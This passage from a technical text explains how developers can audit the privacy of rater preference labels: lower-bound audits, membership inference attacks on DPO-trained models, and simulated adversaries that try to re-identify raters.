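When raters choose between two responses, a substitute label is often the same as the real one, which also makes the audit underestimate the privacy loss. Suppose raters are evenly split and the attacker obtains the label that the device reported at ε = 1. The release can't contain any more information than that, but the attacker still wins only 62% of rounds. By the formula above, this proves an ε of at least 0.47, less than half of the true value. A low figure from this audit is therefore weak evidence of safety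 for preference labels. An audit can only establish a lower bound on the privacy loss, so an upper bound requires a proof.

#### Membership inference

A related test checks whether a particular record was in the training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) presents such an attack for preference data. The attack compares the target model with a reference model, on the principle that a model's training raises the probability of the responses used. One version tests a prompt with a single response. Another tests the whole record, including the rater's preference, which earlier attacks had ignored.

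On two real datasets, models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) were more vulnerable than models trained through a separate reward model. This is because DPO fits the language model directly to the preference records, while the usual method puts a reward model in between. Feng and colleagues' theoretical argument for this explanation leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which normally limits overfitting, so the experiments are better evidence.

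Similar attacks on the data used to pretrain language models have mostly done little better than guessing, partly because those datasets are enormous and the models are trained on most of the text about once. Preference datasets are much smaller, and developers may train on them several times.

In the PrivDPO experiments, protecting the labels almost eliminated an attacker's extra accuracy on training pairs. Models can expose groups as well as individuals. Qi and colleagues found that an attacker could often tell which region a survey record came from by examining a model trained on regional averages.

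None of these attacks identifies a rater. A successful membership attack shows that a record was in the data, and an adversary who has the vendor's assignment log can then look up who labeled it. A failed attack gives no information about who produced the labels in a dataset that the developer publishes separately.

### Replaying the adversary on known raters

The most direct test of anonymity is to simulate a Bayesian adversary on data where the developer knows which rater gave each label. The developer splits each rater's labels into an old set, which represents what the adversary already knows, and a new set, which goes through the actual release procedure. The adversary builds a profile of each rater from the old labels, calculates the probability that each rater produced each released batch, and names the most probable one. The developer then counts the correct guesses.

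A public version of this test could use PRISM because its pseudonymous IDs are persistent, as long as the replay matches batches only to those IDs and not to people.

If an adversary knows the exact offset of each of 1,394 raters, and the developer releases uncorrected scores in batches of 20, the adversary can name the right rater from the offset alone about 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.07% by guessing. With batches of 200, the rate is about 1%. These are rough estimates based on the spread of offsets and the noise from the earlier examples. Offsets are a poor way to identify most raters because so many have similar ones. But a rater who scores 30 points below everyone else is easier to identify, and an average of 1% would hide this. The developer should therefore report the success rate for the most unusual raters separately.

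The developer can find out which assumption matters by running the replay with the labels alone, then adding the comments, the timestamps and the answers of colleagues in the same channel. When the adversary sees only randomised labels, its average success rate should stay below the ceiling from the posterior formula, allowing for chance. If the rate is clearly higher, the software has a fault, the adversary has linked more labels than the developer thought, or the raters' labels are correlated. Using labels from several months earlier would also test whether drift makes raters harder to recognise.

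The test needs enough trials for a pass to be meaningful. If the adversary fails in all of 300 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.27%, the ceiling for one label among 1,000 raters, the developer would need about 1,100 trials without a success.

Even then, the result applies only to the adversary in the test. A real adversary might have a better model, a leaked work schedule or a friend on the project. Language models have already made it much easier to identify people from interviews, so a dataset that passes this year may fail later even if its contents haven't changed. A developer can repeat the test each year and withdraw a model that fails it, but can't recall a dataset that other people have downloaded.
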